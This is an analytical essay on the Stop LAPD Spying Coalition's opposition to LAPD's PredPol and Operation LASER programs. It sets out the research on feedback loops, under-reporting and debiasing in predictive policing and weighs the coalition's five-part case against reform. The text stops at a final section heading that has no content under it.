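# The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's case against fixing predictive policing with fairer algorithms

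## What was predictive policing in Los Angeles, and who fought it?

Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, so that police departments can direct their officers accordingly. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) took up the idea early. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stopping crime before it starts* (2010), Charlie Beck, then the LAPD's chief, said predictive policing would take the department's success against crime to the next level. The department went on to run two such programs, Operation LASER, which it ended in April 2019, and PredPol, which it ended in April 2020.

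The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in the Skid Row district of downtown Los Angeles, campaigned against both. It holds that predictive policing cannot be fixed, and it wants abolition, by which it means an end to police surveillance and to policing itself. Most critics do not go that far. Many researchers and civil liberties groups object that police records carry bias into the forecasts, but they hope that better data, fairer algorithms or outside inspection can reduce the harm.

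### PredPol: forecasting places

PredPol was a commercial program that marked small areas of a map for extra patrols. Jeff Brantingham, an anthropology professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), co-created it, according to Courthouse News. The company behind it renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. LAPD first used the software in 2011, in its Foothill area, and later made it available across the city.

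The fullest account of how the department used it is the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). The Police Commission is the civilian board that oversees LAPD, and the Inspector General investigates on its behalf. Ten years of crime records went into the software: the type of each crime, its place, its date and its time. Nothing about individuals went in. What came out, twice a day, was a set of red boxes on a map, each marking a spot where crime was most likely in a given twelve-hour period. Officers who had no radio call to answer drove to the boxes so that people would see them there. BuzzFeed News gives the size of a box as 500 by 500 feet, or nearly six acres. (The Inspector General's "500 square foot area" must be a slip, since that is the size of a small apartment.)

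By 2019 LAPD used PredPol only for car theft and for burglary or theft from cars. This matters for the argument about bias because owners usually report stolen cars themselves. Car theft records are therefore less affected by where officers patrol than the drug records that Kristian Lum and William Isaac used in their 2016 study of Oakland.

### Operation LASER: zones and a list of people

Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) selected people as well as places. LAPD designed it with a research firm, Justice & Security Strategies, using about $900,000 in federal grants, and launched it in September 2011 in Newton, a division of about 150,000 residents. In the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, the firm's head, Craig Uchida, and colleagues compare the program to laser surgery that removes tumors, here violent repeat offenders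 and gang members, and spares the tissue around them. By August 2012, police had arrested 87 of the first 124 people on their list at least once.

Analysts chose the zones by eye, using mapping software. For Newton, they plotted six years of gun-related crimes, arrests and calls for service and settled on five hotspots. In later years, an analyst drew a box around the densest cluster on a heat map, and the local commanding officer accepted, changed or rejected it. Each zone stayed in place for at least nine months. Inside it, officers identified "anchor points", such as a liquor store or a parking lot, that they connected with the crimes. The department listed eviction and changes to business permits among its possible responses, though the Office of the Inspector General generally found neither in the program's database. The city had 40 zones in December 2018.

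Uchida and colleagues credited LASER with about five fewer violent crimes a month in Newton than the earlier trend predicted, and they found no such drop in 18 other divisions. The program was meant to reduce gun crime, but gun crime did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The firm that evaluated the program had also helped design it. LAPD still began expanding LASER in 2015, and by 2018 was using it in 16 of the city's 21 areas.

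The list of people was the more contentious half. Analysts in each area read arrest reports and field interview cards every day, looking for violence or guns. Officers fill in these cards after stopping and questioning someone, whether or not they make an arrest. When a name stood out, the analyst searched police databases using Palantir software, a step called a "work-up", and added up points. Uchida and colleagues give the original scoring rule, and the Los Angeles Police Department's *Chronic Offenders* (2017), a two-page checklist for analysts, gives the rule as changed that year.

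| Reason for points | Rule at launch | Rule from October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 | 5 |
| Parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Violence | 5 for any violent crime on the person's record | 5 for each violent-crime arrest in the last two years |
| Guns | 5 for any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident involving a gun in the last two years |
| "Quality" police contacts in the last two years | 1 each | 1 each |

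The twelve people with the most points became the area's "chronic offenders", with another five to ten in reserve. For each of them, an analyst made a bulletin with a photograph, home address, vehicles and arrest history, which patrol officers could call up in their cars. Each bulletin carried approved wording that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone gave no ground for a stop or an arrest. But in the check list, the department advised giving patrol officers a few names to look out for, and added that officers who saw these people might "stop them, do a field interview, and let them go".

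Nobody could have reached Newton's top ten without points from police contacts, even though each contact added only one point and a gang label added five. Under the original rule, the other four items together could give a person at most 20 points. Uchida and colleagues report that everyone in the top ten had more than 25 points and that the highest score was 31. So everyone in the top ten had at least six points from police contacts, and the person with the highest score had at least eleven.

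An invented example shows what this allowed. Ray is on probation (5 points), and police records label him a gang member (5). A year ago officers arrested him after a fight, and the prosecutor dropped the case (5, because the 2017 rule counts arrests, not convictions). An analyst also finds three field interview cards and counts each as a quality contact (1 point each), for a total of 18. The twelfth person on the area's list has 21. Over the next two months, officers stop Ray four times near his home, question him, fill in a card and let him go. He now has 22 points and is on the list without having committed a new offense. Patrol officers receive his bulletin and start looking for him, and every card they write can add another point.

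Ray's case is a small version of a feedback loop. The term usually refers to places, as when predictions send police to a neighborhood, police record more crime there, and the new records strengthen the prediction. LAPD deputy chief Dennis Kato told The Intercept (2018) how people got off the list: "If they don't get stopped, they stop being on the list." Kato conceded that this was not ideal. The police did not tell people when they came off the list.

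It is harder to say how often anything like this happened. No LAPD document defined a "quality" contact. Staff told the Office of the Inspector General that it meant a card on which the officer's narrative mentioned a gun in the underlying incident. By that definition, Ray's four stops would have added no points. The 2017 check list has no such limit, only the note "Primarily FIs", meaning field interviews. In the scores that the Inspector General could break down, most people had fewer than five contacts, so the loop cannot have raised their scores much. But several had between 20 and 45, and 45 contacts add as many points as nine arrests for violent crime. Some areas ignored the points and took names from officers.

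LAPD later proposed dropping gang membership and quality contacts from the selection. This is a crude form of debiasing, which means changing the data, the model or its output to reduce a measured disparity between groups. More elaborate methods adjust the forecasts, for example so that neighborhoods with different racial makeups receive similar amounts of patrol.

In an audit, insiders or outsiders check a system's data, results or use against stated standards, as the Inspector General did in a 2019 review. "Reformers" here means anyone who would keep police technology in some form and correct or regulate it. They generally want both debiasing and audits.

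### The coalition

When the coalition began in the summer of 2011, its target was Suspicious Activity Reporting, not predictive policing. This national program grew out of the reforms that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Under it, local police open intelligence files on behavior they think might precede terrorism or other crime. The behavior can be as ordinary as taking photographs in public or asking about a business's opening hours, the examples given in Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities*. The group later learned from a 2014 Inspector General's report that more than 30 percent of these files in Los Angeles concerned Black people, who made up less than 10 percent of the population by The Intercept's figures.

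Hamid Khan, a founder of the coalition and its best-known organizer, came from Pakistan and had set up the South Asian Network, an immigrant rights group, in 1990. In an interview with Rodrigo Ugarte, *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* (2023), Khan said that before going public, the founders spent six to eight months talking with homeless people, day laborers, undocumented immigrants and young people coming out of detention about what it was like to be a suspect. They came to think "privacy" was too narrow a word for the problem. They chose Skid Row as a base because police already closely watched its residents, many of them Black and homeless. Khan calls the district a laboratory where the LAPD tried out license plate readers, body cameras and facial recognition.

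This background shaped how the group does research. Members read articles together and decide as a group which public records to request. For the predictive policing project, they left lawyers out and began with questions such as where the money came from, which led them to request the grant proposal LAPD had sent to the Justice Department. When explaining algorithms to residents, Khan compares them to a milkshake maker, where things go in, something else comes out, and people forget what went in. When the coalition did not receive records, it sued the city for them.

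The other method is confrontation. The Atlantic's *Do Algorithms Have a Place in Policing?* describes Khan swearing at officials during Police Commission meetings, turning away from the commissioners and urging supporters to drown them out with chants. It calls the coalition arguably more successful than any other local activist group at getting LAPD to give up disputed practices. According to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Weekly Update 8/24* (2026), members spent one day in August 2026 at a commission meeting and then at a class on filing records requests. A week later, the group reported in its *WEEKLY UPDATE 08/31* (2026) that it was widening its fight against data-driven policing to include real-time crime centers, where police pool live data such as license plate readings.

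In May 2018 the coalition published its main work on the two programs, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*. The report makes no policy recommendations. In the summary carried by the Community Resource Hub, the coalition says it does not seek more transparency or oversight of an institution it considers violent by design. The title refers to what happens before a shooting. Khan argues that an officer who enters a LASER zone has already heard that the area is dangerous and is readier to shoot. Khan cites Grechario Mack, whom police killed at a mall in the Crenshaw district that Khan says was a LASER zone. The Inspector General looked for uses of force connected with LASER only among people in the offender database, so Khan's claim about zones remains untested.

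The campaign rejected oversight but still used it. One petition, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol & Operation LASER Immediately!*, called on LAPD to drop both programs immediately. A version on MoveOn also demanded that the Inspector General audit the programs to expose human rights violations, rather than to improve them.

### Why the programs ended

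On July 24, 2018, the Police Commission held a special meeting on data-driven policing, where the coalition presented alongside the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California. In a 2021 report reprinted by Black Agenda Report, the coalition claims that its organizing secured these hearings and that they were the first of their kind in the country. Three weeks after the meeting, the commission ordered a review by the Inspector General, and that same month LAPD suspended LASER's chronic offender list. The public learned of the suspension only when the review came out in March 2019.

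Chief Michel Moore then gave reasons that overlap with the coalition's. MyNewsLA quotes Moore as saying that the list had "too many inconsistencies" and raised so many concerns among civil rights advocates and residents that continuing it would have damaged public trust. At a stormy commission meeting on April 9, Moore was still defending the programs, crediting them with the lowest crime rates in years. The next day, he and other leaders ended the rest of LASER. In the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019), department spokesman Josh Rubenstein said that the data was inconsistent and the department wanted to reassess it. The protesters seem to deserve some of the credit, though the Inspector General's findings gave the police a separate reason to end the program.

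PredPol outlasted LASER by a year, and Moore and Khan gave different reasons for its end. In October 2019 the coalition organized a letter from 450 academics who rejected the thinking behind the software. Khan (2020), in *Letter to LA Police Commission Re Predpol*, demanded on March 9 that the commission dismantle it. Moore ended its use on April 15, effective immediately. In the memo he cited only financial reasons, a pandemic freeze on new contracts and the mayor's order to cut spending. Khan told BuzzFeed News that the decision was clearly the result of organizing.

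In March 2019 the Inspector General wrote that LAPD was getting PredPol free of charge, but a year later Moore spoke of projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars (The Next Web, 2020). Both can be true if the free arrangement was running out, and a department that had to start paying during a budget crisis would have had good reason to stop. LAPD had also struggled to measure the software's effect on crime, and the software's critics were at every commission meeting. Khan may be right about why LAPD cut PredPol in particular, but the main evidence is the timing, which the pandemic explains at least as well.

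## What did Lum and Isaac show, and can the bias be removed?

Kristian Lum and William Isaac's Oakland study started an argument among researchers about whether PredPol's forecasts were biased. The argument had lasted more than three years when LAPD dropped PredPol in April 2020. Police records can miss more crime in some neighborhoods than in others, and forecasts made from those records can then widen the gap. These two problems are easy to confuse. Researchers have a reasonable fix for the widening, but the original gap is much harder to correct because it can't be measured from the records alone.

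### How PredPol's model works

PredPol's model comes from earthquake studies. An earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby, and a burglary similarly raises the chance of another one close by, since burglars tend to return to the same areas. Statisticians call this a self-exciting point process. PredPol's founders published the formula, which Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give for each cell of a grid laid over the city:

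λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λₙ(t) is the rate of crime that the model expects in cell n at time t.
- μₙ is the cell's background rate, which does not change with time.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime in the cell, and Σ means adding up the term after it for every such crime.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off.
- ω is the speed at which the effect fades, so that 1/ω is the average wait between a crime and one that it sets off.
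- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

Suppose θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary today raises the cell's expected rate by 0.03 crimes a day, and about half of that increase is left a week later. Each day the software ranks the cells by expected rate and marks the highest as boxes on the patrol map.

The formula doesn't use race or income, but it can only include crimes that police know about. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that the model predicts where someone will report or discover an incident, which may not be where crime happens.

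### The Oakland study

Researchers need a count of crime from another source to find out what police records miss, but for most crimes nobody has one for individual neighborhoods. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, chose drug crime because public health surveys collect data on drug use. To estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square of Oakland, they combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

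The police records differed sharply from these estimates. In 2010, neighborhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly and varied mainly with population density. Ensign and colleagues, who reused the data, compared the area with the most police records to a randomly chosen one. The first had 87 times as many drug incidents (609 versus 7), but its estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high.

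Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the drug records. For every day of 2011, they forecast the next day's drug crime in each square and counted how often each square was a predicted hot spot. Police following these forecasts would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the white rate, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups. Low-income households would also have received a disproportionate share of the patrols.

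The first simulation assumed that patrols did not change the number of crimes police found. In a second one, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent to the crimes observed in each targeted square and used the higher numbers in the following days' forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted squares and elsewhere grew much wider than in the first simulation, as the model placed more and more of the city's drug crime in the squares it was already flagging.

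The 20 percent was an assumption, and nobody had measured it in Oakland. Police departments patrol hot spots to deter crime, and if that works, extra patrols could lower the count.

### Objections and replies

The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* (2018), an essay sympathetic to worries about racial bias, objects that the Oakland scenario was hypothetical. PredPol did not forecast drug crime or use arrest data, and Oakland did not use PredPol.

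Lum and Isaac had already answered most of this in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a follow-up to the study published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). They explained that the article had simplified its description of the data. The Oakland records covered all drug incidents known to police, including those without an arrest, and so resembled the data PredPol used. They chose drug crime because it allowed a comparison with an outside source, and they expected any reasonable model to give similar predictions from the same records.

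This answers the charge that they misunderstood PredPol, but it does not show how biased LAPD's forecasts of car theft were, because those relied mostly on victims' reports. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses supply around 80 percent of crime reports and police on the scene about 6 percent. The 200-fold gap in Oakland's drug arrests is therefore a poor guide to the size of the problem in Los Angeles.

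The objection about drug crime was also only partly true. In 2021 the news outlet The Markup found nearly 9,600 PredPol predictions of drug offenses in Piscataway, New Jersey. PredPol's chief executive replied that the company told police agencies to leave such offenses out, but that the agencies made their own decisions.

Another objection is that the map of drug users shows where they live, which may not be where they commit drug crimes. In HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum acknowledged that the estimates show where drug crime happens only if the two places are the same. Lum and Isaac defended this assumption by citing research that most drug use takes place indoors, and by noting that about 65 percent of the Oakland incidents involved possession rather than selling. A home address is still a weak guide to where the remaining third or so happened, and people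 arrested for possession on a street corner may live across town. This could explain some of the difference between the maps, but only very frequent travel across town could explain all of it.

The second simulation does not depend on where users live. It needs only the assumption that officers record more crime where they patrol more.

### Correcting the feedback

Suppose two districts each have 10 crimes a day, and police record 6 in the first and 4 in the second. Following the forecast, police send extra patrols to the first district and find 20 percent more crime there. Its recorded crime rises to 7.2 a day, and its share of the total rises from 60 to 64 percent. An analyst who knows how much the patrols added can subtract it, but this only returns the figures to 6 and 4, which still understate the 10 crimes that occurred in each district.

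If another city really had 6 crimes a day in one district and 4 in the other, and police recorded every one, its records would be identical to the first city's corrected records. Telling the two cities apart would require outside information, such as a survey of crime victims.

Ensign and colleagues modeled the first part of this problem, the feedback, with an urn of colored balls. Each day somebody draws a ball and puts it back. If it is red, a police officer goes to district A, and if it is black, the officer goes to district B. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same color goes into the urn. When the districts have equal crime rates, the mix of colors settles at a random proportion that depends on the starting mix, so it never comes to reflect the equal rates. If visits to A turn up a crime 10 percent of the time and visits to B 11 percent, every patrol eventually goes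 to B. Adding crimes that residents report reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes officers discover. If officers go to area A on 90 percent of days and area B on the rest, the analyst deletes 90 percent of the incidents they discover in A and 10 percent of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, A produces nine times as many discoveries, and the deletions make the counts equal. They tested this on PredPol with two Oakland areas, where a correct division would have sent 56.7 percent of patrols to the first. They simulated a year 300 times. The first area's share swung widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct figure until they added the deletions, which kept it around that figure, though still with a lot of noise.

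However, Ensign and colleagues assumed that both officers and residents record crime in line with its true rate. They call this one of their most crucial assumptions and warn that the repair might fail without it. In the two-district example, their method corrects for the patrols' extra 1.2 crimes but does not change the 6 and 4.

Replacing PredPol with the simpler density maps used in ordinary hot-spot policing does not get rid of feedback either. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with these maps in 300-day simulations of Baltimore and found that both produced feedback. The simulations sent out 40 or 400 officers, each with a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime in the assigned neighborhood, and added the crimes they detected to the next day's data. PredPol had the smallest average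 gap in police share between Black and White neighborhoods in five of eight scenarios and was the most accurate method in seven.

Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol might do worse over a longer period because its bias grew faster, though in most scenarios the gap in police share grew fastest with a hot-spot map that used one month of data. In some cases the extra patrols went to White neighborhoods, the reverse of Lum and Isaac's result. But the simulation could not show bias from unequal reporting, because it treated recorded crime as all crime and, where it included reports from residents, gave every crime the same 40 percent chance of being reported.

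### When victims do not report

In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested how unequal crime reporting affects predictive policing. They used Bogotá, Colombia, because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 people and publishes results for each of 19 districts. Depending on the district, between 13 and 33 percent of victims had reported the crime to police.

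The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey and deleted the unreported crimes. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the data and had it choose 50 hot spots a day. A model given all the crimes did well everywhere. The model given only reported crimes assigned Usaquén, the district with the lowest reporting rate, 20.4 percent of the hot spots it should have had, and Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported, 126.1 percent. The model used no arrest data and patrols did not affect the simulated crimes, so neither can explain the error.

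Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct the bias by dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the true number, but many were in the wrong places, because a district-wide rate doesn't show which blocks the unreported crimes came from. A full correction would need separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. Those surveys would collect more data about residents, which the coalition opposes for other reasons.

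Guesses about which neighborhoods report less can also be wrong. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44 percent of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial pairings. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews evidence that residents report more crime when they see the police as just and legitimate. Harsh policing could therefore reduce the number of reports from a neighborhood, which would lead the software to recommend fewer patrols there. Reporting rates also change over time, so a survey can go out of date.

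Statistical methods for filling in missing data have not solved this problem. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) found in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* that standard methods typically fail to reduce bias when under-reporting differs between groups, though their own methods had some success.

### Changing the forecast instead

Another approach leaves the records as they are and changes where the patrols go. In 2018 Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, added a penalty to a model like PredPol's. They calculated the amount of patrol per resident for each racial group, squared the difference between each pair of groups and added up the squares. The model then balanced fitting the crime data against keeping that sum small. Two of the researchers, George Mohler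 and Jeffrey Brantingham, disclosed that they had co-founded PredPol and sat on its board.

They trained the model on Indianapolis crime data from 2012 and tested it on 2013, choosing 50 hot spots a day for each of four crime types. Without the penalty, Black residents received 150 to 250 percent of the patrol that white residents did, and Hispanic residents 200 to 400 percent. The penalty made patrol nearly equal across the groups for robbery and car theft, but for assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still received 20 to 35 percent more than white residents. The penalty also reduced accuracy. On a standard index, the ordinary model scored 30 to 250 percent higher than the penalized one.

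That loss of accuracy is hard to interpret, because the researchers measured accuracy against recorded crime. In the two-district example, equal patrols would look like a mistake when checked against the 6 and 4 recorded crimes, although they are right for the 10 and 10 that actually occurred. But if the records were correct, equal patrols would take protection away from the people who suffer the most crime. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and do not try to settle which applies. PredPol never adopted the penalty. Its chief executive told The Markup that it would have reduced protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims.

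Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024), in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, report a repair with a smaller trade-off. Two of the five researchers worked for SoundThinking, the company that sells the software they tested, ResourceRouter. ResourceRouter uses about 150 variables, including weather, past crime and census data. The researchers removed the variables that both correlated strongly with race and most influenced the forecast, retrained the model and repeated the process. Poverty, rented housing and household income were among the variables they removed most often.

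Removing race-related variables barely changed accuracy across four police agencies, probably because the remaining variables carried much of the same information. (One sentence in the results states the opposite about accuracy, apparently because a "not" is missing.) But as Einarsson and colleagues concede, the software may then be sending patrols to the same places as before. If it is, removing the variables is of little use to residents.

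### Tests on real predictions and patrols

The best-known field test took place in Los Angeles between November 2011 and January 2013, when officers in three LAPD divisions received daily maps with 20 boxes. The algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a human analyst picked them on the others, but the officers did not know which. Brantingham and colleagues, two of them PredPol's co-founders, later compared the arrests and found no significant difference in their racial makeup, though arrests inside the boxes went up.

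| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 (adjusted for fewer days) | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the rise to the algorithm's success in picking places with more crime, and the arrest rates per reported crime fit that explanation. Their study is decent evidence that the racial mix of arrests was no worse under the software than under LAPD's analysts. It cannot show that either was unbiased, because both may have had the same bias. Brantingham and colleagues say their results give no guidance on whether the arrests themselves were biased, and they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

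The Markup examined the predictions themselves. Links on an LAPD web page led reporters to an unprotected PredPol storage site containing millions of them. The Markup analyzed 5.9 million predictions from 2018 to 2021, covering 38 cities and counties. In 32 of the 38, the most heavily targeted neighborhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In a mostly white part of Northridge, in Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where almost all the residents were Latino. However, results varied a lot between jurisdictions. The median correlation between predictions and the Black share of a neighborhood was only 0.16, and ten places did not follow the general pattern.

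PredPol's chief executive replied that people in the targeted neighborhoods reported crime at a higher rate. That may well be true, but people can report more crime because more occurs or because they are more willing to call the police. The Markup had no independent count of crime to distinguish between these explanations. It also could not establish what officers did with the predictions, because nearly every department refused to hand over the records.

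Ranae Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) comes closer to showing what the patrols did, using data on prediction boxes, crimes and arrests from an actual deployment in a large urban jurisdiction. According to a short summary of an earlier version, also titled *Algorithmic Policing* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2021), the police there added home and commercial burglary to the crimes PredPol used. This moved some boxes for reasons unrelated to any sudden change in local crime, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of the patrols. Einarsson and colleagues report that Jabri found less serious property and violent crime, but also racially disproportionate effects on arrests, including arrests for minor offenses, so both sides of the debate can find support in the study. The Los Angeles trial had also linked patrols to less crime. Brantingham and colleagues report an average drop of 7.4 percent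 with the algorithm's boxes and 3.5 percent with the analysts', though the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. But the trial's arrest figures only compare one set of boxes with the other, so they cannot show how the patrols changed the racial makeup of arrests.

The newest outside evidence comes from *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), which used anonymized phone data to follow nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities. Officers spent 0.36 percent more time in a neighborhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents, or nearly a fifth more for a difference of 50 points. The disparity remained after the researchers accounted for population density, socioeconomic status and crime-driven demand for policing. An analyst could use such data to check how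 much of a neighborhood's recorded crime might come from heavier patrols, without relying on the department's own account of where its officers went.

Nothing comparable exists for the crimes that victims never report. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026), published in November, offers a way to flag areas whose reporting patterns differ from those of otherwise similar areas. The paper cautions that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of missing crime. A flagged area would be a sensible place to start a victim survey, but if police under-record crime in a whole group of similar neighborhoods, the method would not flag any of them.

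## Why does the coalition say that better data and audits cannot fix it?

A good victim survey would help researchers correct police records, but the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition does not want police to have one. It explained why in *Predictive Policing* (2016), an open letter answering *Stuck in a Pattern*, a report by the Washington advocacy group Upturn. The report sharply criticized predictive policing but recommended improvements to it. The coalition replied that reforming surveillance technology only legitimizes its expansion.

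It has added to this case in later letters and essays. Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. Police records reflect policing. Officers stop and arrest Black and Latino people more than others, the coalition wrote in the 2016 letter, so these people appear more often in the data behind the forecasts.
2. The skew comes from the institution. "The issue at hand is not the data itself", according to the same letter, but the racism built into law enforcement.
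3. Even an accurate forecast would send police to harm the same people. Shakeer Rahman, a lawyer and organizer with the coalition, takes this view: Rahman (2022), in *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform*, argues that whether a technology is just depends mainly on who uses it.
4. Better data means more surveillance. The 2016 letter opposes giving police any further access to data, including health information and victim surveys.
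5. Audits and oversight make programs look legitimate and so harder to end. The coalition makes this case in *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020).

The coalition objects even to accurate forecasts, so correcting for the way police practice skews the records would not answer its objection.

### Skewed records

Like the coalition, Lum and Isaac hold that police records partly reflect where police look. But they criticized models that do not correct for unrepresentative data, which does not rule out a model that does. The coalition rejects corrected models too, because their forecasts would still go to the same officers.

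LAPD figures support the claim about records more strongly for Black than for Latino residents. Black people made up 9 percent of the city's population but 33 percent of the pedestrians officers stopped between July 2012 and June 2014, Courthouse News reports. Latino residents made up 47 percent of the population and 46 percent of the stops, though officers still stopped them at about 1.7 times the white rate. These figures alone don't show how much of the disparity comes from officers' choices and how much from differences in crime.

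The coalition also argued that LASER discriminated by proxy. LAPD did not score people by race, but gang labels and parole records could stand in for it, as the argument was reported in KFI AM 640's *LAPD Chief to Outline New Data Policies* (2019). The Office of the Inspector General found that of the 233 people marked as active on LASER's list, 53 percent were Latino, 31 percent Black and 15 percent white. Among arrests for serious violent crime, the shares were 49, 34 and 12 percent. LASER's selection therefore seems to have added little racial skew beyond what was already in the arrests. But the coalition thinks the arrests are biased too, so this comparison does not rebut its argument.

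Two of the coalition's figures need more care. *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* says that a fifth of the people on the list had no earlier arrests or police contact. Rahman says the same about arrests, citing the Inspector General's review. But the Inspector General counted people with zero points, 112 out of 637, and said this was apparently because some areas never calculated scores. Those 112 people may have had long arrest records.

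The coalition also says that nearly half of the people targeted were Black, well above the Inspector General's 31 percent. The Inspector General checked only active names, so if both figures describe the same database, more than half of the 403 inactive people must have been Black.

### The harm of an accurate forecast

Rahman compares data tools to the water hoses and dogs that police used against the Black freedom movement in the 1960s. Few people think of hoses or dogs as harmful when others use them. As evidence that LASER was harmful when the LAPD used it, Rahman points to six people whom police killed in LASER zones during six months of 2016. All six were Black or Latino, four were teenagers, and police shot four in the back.

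These deaths are weak evidence of the zones' effect. Analysts drew the zones around gun crime, so police shootings would probably have clustered there even without LASER. A fair test would compare the zones with similar neighborhoods that had none, and Rahman offers no such comparison.

PredPol seems to have brought much lighter contact. The Inspector General counted 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes in January 2019, and about 74 percent lasted less than a minute. Most were probably officers driving through. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained an LAPD building. Some visits were much longer, though, and the location data could not show what officers did during them.

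Police may also prevent deaths. In *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022) estimated that each additional officer in an American city prevents about 0.1 homicides a year. Per capita, the benefit was twice as large for Black people as for white people. But larger forces also made more arrests for low-level offenses, disproportionately of Black people, and cities with large Black populations gained less from hiring police. The case for sending officers to particular places is separate, and R Street's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* describes the evidence for hot-spot policing as some of the strongest in criminology.

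If ten more officers prevent one homicide a year, policing helps as well as harms the people who are policed most. That estimate is not enough to decide how many low-level arrests a prevented death would justify. It also doesn't cover the coalition's alternative, set out in the 2016 letter, which is for the city to move surveillance money into housing, education, health centers, youth programs and jobs. Nobody in this dispute has measured what that would do for the same neighborhoods. The claim that accurate forecasts do net harm is therefore unproven, and the homicide figures are evidence against it.

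Without algorithms, police would still have to decide where to patrol, and officers' own judgment may be no less biased. LASER gives some idea of how officers choose when they don't rely on a formula. Five of the eight areas the Inspector General visited took names for the list from informal referrals, and two ignored the points altogether. In the Los Angeles field trial of PredPol, the racial mix of arrests was about the same whether a human analyst or the algorithm had chosen the boxes.

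Rahman accepts that human judgment is biased but draws a different conclusion, asking that without abolition, "what's left besides the subjective racism that data was supposed to replace?" The reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already think policing does more harm than good. Anyone who expects patrols to continue still needs to know which way of directing them is less biased.

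### Who gets the data

In the 2016 letter, the coalition objected to the idea that police need public health information and victim surveys to see a community's problems. It warned that police could use this information to criminalize people, and that survivors of crime may have chosen not to share it with police. The objection covers much the same kind of data as the public health survey that Lum and Isaac used to expose the bias in Oakland.

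Upturn's wording was narrower, at least in *Predictive policing is happening now*, a summary by the report's lead author. The summary recommends including "more data that reflects community priorities". It suggests tracking every use of coercive authority by police. It also suggests asking victims about the officers who dealt with them, to judge the police rather than to find unreported crime. It does not propose giving health records to police, so the coalition's complaint about those records can only concern the full report.

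The privacy objection is strong when police would hold information about identifiable people, but weaker when they would see only anonymous totals. Lum and Isaac exposed the gap in Oakland's records without police seeing anyone's survey answers. Repairing the forecasts would be more intrusive. The work on Bogotá suggests that it would take surveys of hundreds of small areas, and the smaller the area, the easier it is to work out who gave which answer. The coalition's objection is therefore stronger against using outside data to repair forecasts than against using it to reveal bias.

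The coalition also doubts that police would listen to residents. Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2020), a letter to the Police Commission signed by Hamid Khan, accuses LAPD of treating Black residents' answers to a 2016 survey as unreliable perceptions while accepting other residents' answers as experience.

### The algorithmic ecology

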